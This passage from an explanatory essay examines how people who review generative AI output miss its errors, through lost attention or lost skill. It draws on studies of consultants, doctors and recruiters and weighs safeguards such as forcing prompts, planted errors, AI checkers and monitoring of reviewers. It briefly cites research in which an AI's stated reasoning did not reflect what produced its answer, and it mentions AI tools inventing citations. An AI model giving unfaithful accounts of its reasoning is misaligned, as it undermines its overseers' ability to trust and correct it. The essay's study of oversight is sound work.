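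The researchers also set a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. According to Mollick, one of the researchers, the problem combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. Consultants without AI got it right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for those with AI.

In the paper, 65 per cent of consultants with AI reached the correct answer, compared with 84 per cent of those without it. That is a drop of 19 percentage points, or about 23 per cent fewer correct answers. Some accounts, such as one in the Korea JoongAng Daily, say that consultants with AI were "19 percent less likely" to reach the correct answer, which would be a smaller drop, to 68 per cent.

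Lost skill can't explain this result, because the consultants hadn't used GPT-4 for long enough to forget how to analyse a business problem. The two groups were comparable, so about 84 in every 100 consultants with GPT-4 could presumably have solved the problem by themselves, but only 65 answered correctly. At least 19 in 100 therefore had the ability and still gave a wrong answer, which is more than half of the 35 who went wrong.

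It is less clear what the consultants did instead of using their ability. Mollick says the AI made it more likely that they "fell asleep at the wheel", which suggests they didn't check its answer. But a consultant could also have read GPT-4's answer carefully and found it convincing. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, where Dell'Acqua works, warns in its summary of the paper that polished output is not the same as sound reasoning. Solving a problem and finding the flaw in someone else's solution may also be different skills, and the 84 per cent figure measures only the first.

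The experiment doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in their ordinary work, because the researchers chose the problem for its difficulty. Current models may well solve it, but consultants would still need to find out where those models fail.

### Physicians with faulty diagnostic advice

The consultants chose what to ask GPT-4, so they didn't all see the same wrong answer. A 2025 trial with doctors controlled the errors more tightly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors who received some erroneous recommendations from a language model with doctors who received only error-free ones. All the doctors were trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult it. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, names the model as ChatGPT-4o.

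AI-Rx, a health-care newsletter, gives figures that appear to come from this trial. The comparison group scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic accuracy, and the group given faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The gap was 18.3 points for the diagnosis that doctors ranked first.

AI-Rx describes the 14 points as a reduction "from AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the effect of errors in that advice. It had no group working without AI to show how the doctors would have scored alone. If they would have scored 75 per cent, error-free advice raised their score by about 10 points and faulty advice lowered it by about 4. If they would have scored 85 per cent, error-free advice made no difference and faulty advice lowered their score by 14 points. The trial cannot distinguish between these cases, and only the second would show that AI errors regularly cause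 doctors to miss diagnoses they would otherwise have made.

The newsletter also concludes that automation bias is "a neurobiology problem" and not an education problem, because trained doctors still followed wrong advice. Diagnostic scores can't establish a neurobiological cause. All the doctors had been trained, so the trial also can't show how much the training helped. It does show that this kind of training isn't enough to protect people, which fits the earlier laboratory finding that instructions don't prevent automation bias.

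### Recruiters with better and worse advice

If people check a tool's output less when they trust it more, a better tool could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The AI was a predictive algorithm that recommended whether to interview a candidate, so it wrote no text that could persuade or mislead the recruiters.

Dell'Acqua starts from a simple model. A recruiter can follow the algorithm or make an effort, C, to work out the right answer herself. She makes the effort only if the algorithm's chance of being wrong is higher than C. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her and C is 0.2. If the algorithm is right 75 per cent of the time, its 25 per cent chance of error exceeds C, so she checks every candidate and gets them all right. If it is right 85 per cent of the time, she follows it without checking, and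 15 per cent of her decisions are wrong. She is better off, because 0.85 is more than the 0.8 she would have left after subtracting the effort of checking, but her employer gets fewer correct decisions than with the less accurate algorithm.

In the experiment, each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, based only on the candidate's mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters got their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They judged the first 4 applications without AI and the next 8 with whatever help they had been assigned, and learned after each of these whether they were right. The results come from the last 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback.

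The table gives approximate averages, which combine the results of the group without AI with the estimated effects of each kind of advice.

| Advice | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

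Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent about ten seconds longer on each application. They didn't open significantly more sections of each one, so they spent the extra time thinking about roughly the same information.

The effect on recruiters' decisions is much less certain. The difference between 75 and 74 per cent correct could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the better algorithm led to worse decisions rests on a second measure, which also counts how confident recruiters were. On its scale from 1 to 10, recruiters with the weaker algorithm scored about 7.4 and those with the better one about 7.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Mollick goes further in his popular account, saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. The paper's figures don't support that,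 since recruiters scored slightly higher on both measures with the better algorithm than with none.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the algorithm with 85 per cent accuracy would have done much better without the recruiters, who brought accuracy down to about 74 per cent. On this evidence, the recruiters trusted the algorithm too little. Even those with almost perfect advice rejected about 15 per cent of it.

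Collins also doubts that the algorithms' accuracy explains the difference between the groups. Recruiters read in the instructions that the better algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". They may have responded more to these words than to the percentages. If so, an employer could keep the better algorithm and describe it less favorably. Collins expects that the differences in accuracy wouldn't replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

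The averages also allow a rough estimate of how many wrong recommendations recruiters accepted. If F is the share of recommendations they followed, W the share that were wrong and A the share of their final decisions that were correct, then

wrong recommendations followed = (F + W − A) / 2.

By this estimate, recruiters accepted the algorithm's errors on about 7 in every 100 applications with the better algorithm and only one or two with the weaker one. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm would therefore have caught nearly all of its 25 errors, which is hard to believe of people who got only 72 per cent right by themselves. The estimate for the weaker algorithm is also fragile, since it would double if that algorithm's true accuracy were 72 per cent instead of 75.

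If the estimate is roughly right, recruiters with the weaker algorithm were more vigilant but also rejected more correct recommendations, about 23 in every 100 applications, compared with 18 for those with the better algorithm. A reviewer who distrusts everything will catch most errors, so a count of the errors people miss should come with a count of the correct answers they reject.

These recruiters had to predict a candidate's test score from a few facts, and the algorithm was better at this than they were, so deferring to it made sense on average. Deferring to the tool would not make sense for the heat pump analyst, because she can establish from the right data that the market is worth €5 billion and that the tool's figure of €9 billion is wrong.

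### Whether skill protects people

Dell'Acqua says that the benefits of the weaker algorithm came mainly from experienced recruiters. The table shows how much each kind of advice raised the share of correct decisions among recruiters who agreed that they had considerable experience and among the rest.

| Advice | More experienced recruiters | Less experienced recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Right about 75% of the time | +3.1 points | +0.4 points |
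| Right about 85% of the time | +1.0 points | +2.5 points |
| Right more than 99% of the time | +10.9 points | +16.8 points |

The pattern makes sense if experienced people rely more on their own judgement, which would help them when the advice is often wrong and hurt them when it is nearly perfect. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance for any of the three differences between the two groups. Recruiters' self-rated experience is also a weak measure of how well they can judge mathematical ability from a job application.

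An experienced recruiter who overrides advice more often may not be better at telling good advice from bad. She might need less evidence before she disagrees, just as a watcher in a vigilance experiment can report more signals without seeing any better. To show that her experience protects her, researchers would have to find that she rejects more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

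There is better evidence that knowledge helps people recognise an error once they are looking for it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who had learned a library without AI did better on questions about code they were told was faulty. In Lee and colleagues' survey, some office workers said they couldn't tell whether an answer was right when they didn't know the subject.

But people can fail to apply relevant knowledge they have, as the result for the consultants who used GPT-4 suggests. The doctors in the diagnostic trial were fully qualified, and experts in the older monitoring experiments also missed failures when they were busy.

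Mitchell and colleagues add that experts tend to over-rely on AI in work slightly outside their expertise. Their example is an experienced software developer who uses an AI agent to write code in a new programming language. She knows what good software looks like in general, and the agent's code may pass every check she knows to make. A beginner might be more suspicious because she knows how little she understands. The analyst could have the same problem if her firm asked her to cover heat pumps in Japan, where the tool might make mistakes about distribution that her European experience wouldn't prepare her to notice.

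None of these experiments compares experts with novices on the same wrong answers from generative AI. The doctors' trial included no students. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, says that research on automation bias at that stage of training is still limited. Comparing the students' results with the doctors' wouldn't show which group is better at catching errors, since a case that is hard for a student may be routine for a doctor.

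### How attention and skill combine

A person catches an error only if she checks the output and also recognises that it is wrong. This can be written as

missed errors = e × (1 − c × r),

where e is the share of outputs that contain an error, c is the chance that she checks an output, and r is the chance that she recognises the error if she does check. Lost attention lowers c and lost skill lowers r.

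The values in the table are invented. They compare an older tool with a newer one that makes half as many errors.

| Situation | e | c | r | Missed errors per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool | 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Newer tool, people unchanged | 5% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Newer tool, people check less | 5% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Newer tool, people have lost skill | 5% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
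| Newer tool, people check less and have lost skill | 5% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

With these values, either loss alone removes most of the newer tool's benefit but leaves the firm slightly better off than before. The firm is worse off only if both occur. The newer tool does more harm than the older one if people catch fewer than 44 per cent of its errors. This would happen if the chance of checking fell below 0.55 while skill stayed the same, or if the chance of recognising an error fell below about 0.49 while checking stayed the same.

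Because the formula multiplies the two chances, raising either one prevents more missed errors when the other is high. A firm in the last row has 3.2 missed errors. Getting people to check as often as they used to would reduce that by 0.9, and restoring their skill alone would reduce it by 0.6. Doing both would reduce it by 1.8, more than the separate gains combined (1.5).

In practice, checking and recognition affect each other, although the formula treats them as separate. An analyst who knows the market well may notice the €9 billion figure while looking for spelling mistakes, and her skill then prompts her to check it. Losing that skill can therefore lower both c and r, unless she checks more because she no longer trusts her first impression.

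Reviewers can become less likely to recognise an error without losing any skill, because better tools may stop making obvious errors before subtle ones. Suppose that 6 of the older tool's 10 errors are obvious, and reviewers who check recognise 95 per cent of them. The other 4 are subtle, and reviewers recognise 57.5 per cent of those. The average is 80 per cent, as in the table. If the newer tool makes only one of the obvious errors but all 4 of the subtle ones, the average falls to 65 per cent. With the chance of checking unchanged at 0.9, reviewers miss about 2.1 errors per 100 outputs, compared with 1.4 if the average had stayed at 80 per cent. A manager who saw this drop might wrongly conclude that her staff had lost skill and send them on a refresher course.

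The formula also counts every error equally and gives a rate rather than a total. If the newer tool halves the rate of missed errors from 2.8 to 1.4 but the firm produces twice as many reports with it, clients receive as many wrong reports as before. That could still be worthwhile, since they also receive many more correct ones.

Most evidence about missed errors combines how often people check outputs with how well they recognise errors when they do. If reviewers catch 48 per cent of errors, they may check 60 per cent of outputs and recognise 80 per cent of the errors in them, or check 80 per cent and recognise 60 per cent. The experiments with consultants and doctors can't show which is more likely, and they were too short for anyone's skill to fade.

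### Reports from workplaces

Workplace reports might be more useful for studying skill loss, because they can cover people who have used generative AI for a year or more and could have lost skill. Lawyers have filed court documents that cite cases an AI tool invented. Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references.

Looking up a citation takes a minute or two and very little legal knowledge. A lawyer who had checked would almost certainly have found that the case didn't exist, so r is close to 1 and the failure lies mostly in c. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. An invented citation would make someone who thinks this way less likely to check the answer.

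Even so, lost skill could have played some part. A lawyer who has left her legal research to software for two years might be less likely to find an unfamiliar, invented case odd than one who reads case law every week. News reports about the filing seldom describe what the lawyer knew two years earlier or how long she spent on the document.

These cases are also a biased sample of errors. Anyone can prove that an invented court decision doesn't exist, and the error makes a simple news story. If an AI tool misreads a real decision in a plausible way, a reader needs legal skill to notice, and the error may never come to light. Lost skill would do the most damage with these misreadings, so people who follow the news could conclude that haste is the whole problem even if lost skill were common.

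In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI in hiring, between September and December 2025. They found most of the participants by contacting 560 people on LinkedIn, so those who agreed may not be typical.

Many of the recruiters said they made the decisions and the AI did only minor tasks. But several also described passing on its work with little or no checking. One didn't feel she had to double-check whom the software had filtered out. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15 per cent of applicants an AI agent had approved. A third gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

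Someone will probably notice at the interview if the software has wrongly approved an applicant. Recruiters are unlikely to learn that it has wrongly rejected one, because she is never interviewed, so the error doesn't reduce their trust in the software. The analyst has a better chance of learning about mistakes, because a client who knows the heat pump market may complain.

One director of recruitment told Surati and colleagues that his staff had used AI to write a rubric for scoring candidates and had started using it without a proper review. They missed that the seventh item didn't belong there. He thought this was because it was neither the first item nor the last, which suggests that they skimmed the list. But when the item came up, they asked him whether they should have asked candidates about it, so they seem not to have recognised the error even when they were looking at it. The story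 suggests both poor attention and poor judgement, but we can't tell from it whether these recruiters would have judged any better before they had AI.

Surati and colleagues describe this case as negligence "to the point of deskilling", which conflates the two explanations. They also count it as deskilling when recruiters hand tasks to AI without thinking about whether they should. That may just be a bad habit, which a person can drop much faster than she can relearn a skill.

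One recruiter with a year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she didn't want to end up unable to do her job without it. If she can't do some parts of the job, she probably never learned them, since a year is little time to learn a skill and then lose it. Another recruiter used AI to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand. She said she would know much more if someone had trained her, and compared her work to reading from a prompter. She could presumably ask a candidate a good question without knowing whether the answer was right. A third had used ChatGPT to learn Excel formulas and could now write one type without help, so the effects on skill were mixed.

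Office workers in South Korea have described similar doubts. One told the Korea JoongAng Daily that they have AI grade their reports and keep revising until the score is at least 95. They said they sometimes wonder whether they could still write a good report alone. This worker relies on AI for much of the judging as well as some of the writing. If the AI gives a high score to a report with a wrong figure in it, checking again with the same AI may not catch the error. Another worker felt less able to find problems without AI. Neither had taken a test to check whether their skills had declined.

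Software developers who supervise AI agents report trouble paying attention and following the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who found the job stultifying, and research in which developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review and struggled to find and fix even simple problems. As with the earlier studies of programmers, these struggles may only reflect unfamiliar code, not lost skill. Some of Anthropic's staff worry that, over time, supervising Claude may erode the coding skills they need to supervise it. They are well placed to notice such a loss, but their worry doesn't show that it has happened.

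### The test that is missing

None of the studies described so far tracks the same workers as they use AI, measurably lose skill, and then fail to catch AI errors. The experiments that gave consultants and doctors wrong output were short. The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work but not whether they caught the AI's mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers had no earlier skill with the library to lose.

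Connecting these pieces would take a fairly long experiment. Researchers could recruit analysts who don't yet use AI for their reports and give them all two tests. In one, the analysts would build a market model by hand. In the other, the analysts would review drafts containing errors the researchers had planted, while software recorded which sources they opened. If an analyst missed an error, the researchers would tell her the draft contained one and ask her to find it. They could estimate how often she checks from the sources she opened, and her second attempt would show whether she could recognise the error when she was looking for it.

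Half of the analysts, chosen at random, would then use AI for a year while the others worked by hand, and all of them would repeat both tests with new drafts. If the AI group got worse, compared with the other group, at both building models and finding errors they knew were there, AI would have reduced both skills. If they found errors as well as before when told to look, but missed more in the ordinary review, the problem would be attention. If they got worse at building models but not at reviewing them, the lost skill would matter mainly when the tool was down.

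To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 80 to 70 per cent, such a study would need about 290 errors in each group. Fifteen analysts per group would be enough if each reviewed 20 errors. In practice the study would need more analysts, though not thousands, because results from the same person tend to be similar.

Planting many errors in a short test would overstate how well an analyst checks AI output in her normal work. She will soon become suspicious if she meets 20 errors in a day of testing, but if her usual tool gets one figure in 400 wrong, she may go for weeks without seeing any. Researchers could instead spread the planted errors over several months of real work and correct any she missed before the report reached a client, but they would have to plant them rarely enough that she didn't start looking for them.

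## Tests of ways to keep people skilled and attentive

Employers can try to keep people skilled and attentive without waiting for such a study. Bainbridge discussed seven ways to do this in a plant and saw a difficulty with each. All have a rough equivalent in an office that uses generative AI.

| Measure for a plant | The difficulty she saw | Closest equivalent in an office |
|---|---|---|
| A short spell of hands-on control in every shift | Managers may find the idea laughable | Regular work without AI |
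| Practice on a simulator | Nobody can simulate an unknown fault | Exercises with old reports |
| Training in general strategies | Trainees can practise only with what people already know about the plant | Training in how to test a figure |
| Alarms | Too many confuse people, and someone must notice when one fails | A second AI that checks the first |
| Computers that decide in ways people can follow | They may be less efficient | Plans and explanations |
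| Machines that fail obviously | Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it | AI that admits when it is unsure |
| More frequent signals for the operator to catch | Operators stop trusting a computer that fails more often | Planted errors |

### Regular work without AI

Aviation regulators recommend some manual flying, which is similar to setting aside time for hands-on work. In a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to promote it. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* reports that flight data had shown an increase in manual handling errors. The NBAA (2013), a business-aviation association, says the FAA recommended flying by hand when workload is low. The European regulator, EASA, followed that April with *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), a bulletin whose recommendations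 are not mandatory.

*Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that a second FAA alert asked airlines to let crews judge when conditions suit manual flying. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that five years later the FAA still saw weaknesses in how crews manage automation, so either encouragement wasn't enough or airlines didn't act on it. The FAA then issued *Flightpath Management* (2022), which covers manual flying and monitoring together.

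This guidance concerns retained skill, and it reflects regulators' beliefs rather than measurements of how much pilots gain. It may also favour the wrong practice. In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, pilots handled the controls well but had trouble keeping track of their position, and steering by hand during quiet cruise flight mostly exercises control handling. FAA training material cites that study for the claim that cognitive skills erode quickly without practice, but the study didn't measure how quickly skills erode.

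An analyst could make the same mistake by writing her own paragraphs while the AI tool reconciles the sales figures. To keep the skill of catching double counting, she has to reconcile the figures herself. Suppose the heat pump report takes her six hours by hand and one with the tool. If she does one of the year's four reports by hand, she spends nine hours on them instead of four, but still saves 15 of the 20 hours she would save by using the tool for all four.

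Nobody knows whether once a year is enough. The Polish endoscopists did almost half of their examinations without AI and still found fewer growths in those examinations than before. The Japanese endoscopists also worked both with and without AI, but showed no decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work for people who oversee AI, but they don't say how much.

Exercises would take less time. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast reactions required a realistic one. An analyst doesn't need fast reactions, so an old report with a known error would be enough. But Bainbridge also cited research showing that people who learn to recognise particular faults aren't ready for unfamiliar ones. An analyst who has practised finding double counting may miss a currency error. A general strategy, such as working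 out the market size a second way from unit sales and typical prices, would help the analyst find both kinds of error.

### Making people wait or answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a device that makes people think before they accept an answer, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such functions with 199 people recruited online.

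Participants saw pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants got the advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, give their own answer first, or click a button to see it. Another group had no AI.

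| | No AI | Immediate advice | Wait, answer first or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the forcing functions more than tripled the share of people who picked the right ingredient, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. They reduced the share who followed the AI by less, 0.36 standard deviations. People still did much worse on these questions than people without AI, and the forcing functions made no significant difference to overall results.

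Part of the reason is that the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. People with a forcing function may also have rejected more good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, about 67 per cent of them picked the right ingredient, compared with about 72 per cent of those who saw the advice immediately. A firm would therefore gain most from forcing functions where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction.

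Users found the forcing functions more complex and liked them slightly less, scoring them 3.62 out of 5 compared with 3.78 for immediate advice, though the difference in liking could be chance. The gap was clearer among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking. They gave the forcing functions 3.44 and immediate advice 3.75. These people also benefited most from the forcing functions. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both choices right rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while for everyone else it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Across the experiment, people tended to do better against wrong advice with the versions they liked and trusted less. Employers who choose an AI tool by staff preference may therefore get the one whose wrong advice staff are most likely to follow.

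The experiment measured errors caught in sessions of about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether answering first preserves skill. It also found no significant difference between the three devices. Waiting 30 seconds for each of the 80 figures in her report would take the analyst 40 minutes, while writing down her own estimate of the market size before she opens the draft would take perhaps a minute. If she writes "about €5 billion", she is unlikely to overlook the tool's €9 billion. If she can't make an estimate, she learns that she isn't ready to check the figure.

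Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether it helped to tell people when the AI was unsure. Some of the people who got immediate advice also saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was unsure. They did not do statistically significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

### Prompts that question the output

Software can ask people questions about the AI's answer or criticise the answer, instead of making them wait. Researchers at Microsoft Research have tested both questions and criticism on office tasks. The lab's Tools for Thought group, which includes Advait Sarkar, works on software that supports thinking.

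In *It makes you think* (2025), Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues asked 24 people to use AI to shortlist either charities for grants or films for a family evening. The AI suggested criteria, and half of the participants also saw a "provocation" of one or two sentences beside each criterion, such as a warning that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee a successful project.

People who saw provocations showed signs of critical thinking in interviews and in remarks during the task. Their shortlists also varied more. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median overlap for charities was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them. For films, it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without them. With so few people, chance could explain these differences, and the researchers found no significant effect on how often people reflected aloud or on questionnaires about reflection and trust. The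 task had no correct shortlist, so the study examined attention and thinking rather than whether people caught errors.

A larger experiment did plant errors. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks and the resulting drafts. Three of the plans contained a mistake (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps). One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

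People who had to identify an assumption accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people who got no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". Any benefit may have been small because everyone rated the draft twice and could earn a bonus for good feedback, which already gave them reasons to look closely.

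In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question roughly halved the odds of a correct judgement compared with no prompt. The four groups ranked in exactly the reverse of their original order, and the tasks with errors, which people had found harder, appeared easier. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted wrong judgements as right ones. If so, the assumptions question helped, roughly halving the odds of a wrong judgement. Until someone checks the data, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

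The prompts didn't raise the mental effort people reported, and users thought the what-if question was more helpful, although it was associated with the worst results. For the heat pump report, a useful prompt would ask what the tool assumed when it added the two sales series. Ghosh and colleagues had people choose from possible assumptions that an AI had written in advance. An option such as "the two series don't overlap" might alert even a junior who had never heard of double counting. The prompt would then supply some of the knowledge she lacked as well as direct her attention.

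Plans like these resemble what Bainbridge wanted, a computer that decides in ways people can follow, so that an operator who disagrees with it can trace its decisions back to where the disagreement began. That works only if the computer's account is true. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an AI's stated reasoning didn't reflect what had led to its answer. Ghosh and colleagues made sure that every draft matched its plan, so they didn't test what happens when a plan is sensible but the draft doesn't follow it. Explanations alone also didn't protect the participants who judged meals.

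### Planted errors

People catch more errors when errors are more common, so a firm could deliberately add some. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Airports already do something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The two studies of baggage screening that Mitchell and colleagues cite examine whether such images measure screeners' performance well, which is a separate question from whether the images keep screeners alert.

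Bainbridge objected that operators lose trust in a computer that fails more often. An office can partly avoid this by telling staff that it plants errors and by revealing each one after the review. Some loss of trust may be useful if people trust the tool too much, but the recruiters who used a less accurate algorithm also seem to have rejected more of its good advice.

Planted errors measure a firm's catch rate more reliably than one person's. Suppose ten analysts each review 50 drafts a year, and the firm plants an error in one draft in ten. If they catch 40 of the 50 planted errors, the firm can be fairly sure that its true catch rate is between about 67 and 89 per cent. But each analyst has seen only five of them. Someone who reliably catches 80 per cent will still miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time, so a manager who retrained everyone with two or more misses would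 retrain many people who didn't need it.

A manager also can't tell from a missed error whether the analyst needs rest or more knowledge, unless the manager asks her to look again. Planting errors takes time, because someone has to invent plausible ones, keep a list of them and make sure that none reaches a client.

### A second AI as the checker

An AI can serve as an alarm by checking another AI's work. It can read all 80 figures in every report, and boredom doesn't affect it. Anthropic estimated that an automated review would have caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents. This suggests that such checks can find errors that people miss, though the company was assessing its own product.

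Mitchell and colleagues suggest automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. For example, ordinary software can confirm that a cited court case exists or that a column adds up. Once it does so reliably, nobody has to stay alert for those errors.

Judgement is harder to delegate to a second AI. Suppose an AI tool makes 100 errors, of which 60 are slips, such as a wrong total, and 40 are misunderstandings, such as treating wholesalers' sales as separate from manufacturers'. A second AI with similar training may share the misunderstandings. If it catches 90 per cent of the slips but only 10 per cent of the misunderstandings, 42 errors remain, and 36 of them are misunderstandings. Adding the second AI helps clients if the analyst checks as well as before. But she meets fewer errors, most of them hard to spot, and gets less practice on the easy ones. She may also check less because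 she thinks the second AI has already checked.

False alarms would make this worse. Bainbridge warned that "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help". If the tool gets one figure in 400 wrong, a report of 80 figures contains an average of 0.2 errors. If the second AI catches half of these but also flags 5 per cent of the correct figures, the analyst gets about four false flags per report and one true flag every ten reports, so only about one flag in 40 marks a real error.

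She also asked who notices when the alarm system isn't working. She was willing to have "alarms on alarms", but a third AI that checks the second raises the same question. At some point a person has to test the checker, for example by giving it reports with known errors. This is a much smaller job than reading every report, so using an AI checker can still be worthwhile. But it may require more skill than reading the reports, since the tester must think of errors that both AIs would miss.

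### Safeguards for people who supervise agents

Mitchell and colleagues include many of these measures in a list of safeguards for AI agents. They also propose changes to the working day, such as compulsory breaks, sharing long tasks among several people, and rotating staff between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Under their proposals, employers would train people to recognise when their attention is fading. They report no trial of these safeguards, separately or together, so the case for each depends on other research.

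Breaks helped people who watched a dial in Mackworth's experiments, but reviewing an AI agent's work involves more than watching. A reviewer who stops for 10 minutes every hour loses a sixth of her reviewing time, though she could use it for something else. Rotating between tasks has a similar effect on attention, but it preserves skill only if she moves to work that she does without AI.

Training people to notice their own fatigue takes little time, but it may not help much. People judge their own awareness poorly, and earlier kinds of training didn't prevent automation bias.

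Another safeguard, which could save time, is for an employer to decide in advance what an agent may do without permission. The agent would then interrupt people less, which should reduce approval fatigue. The programmer who gets 60 requests a day, of which one in 500 is dangerous, would get only six if the agent could carry out 54 harmless actions without asking. One in 50 of the remaining requests would be dangerous, and she would have more time and more reason to read each one. But this works only if someone can tell beforehand which actions are harmless. If a dangerous action is mistaken for a harmless one, nobody will be asked to approve it.

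Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewers. If someone approves work faster and faster while rejecting none of it, she may have stopped reading, or she may have become better at the job. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that her employer times her can leave a document open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues describe two of their measures as new proposals: tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its user tires.

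They would also change reviewers' incentives for approving work by removing output targets and rewarding careful checking, which addresses a cause that prompts and training don't. The sales representative in Lee and colleagues' survey who feared missing a daily quota would probably have clicked through any question that delayed the next sale. Breaks and rotation have a similar advantage because a manager can schedule them, so they don't depend on a tired reviewer's judgement.
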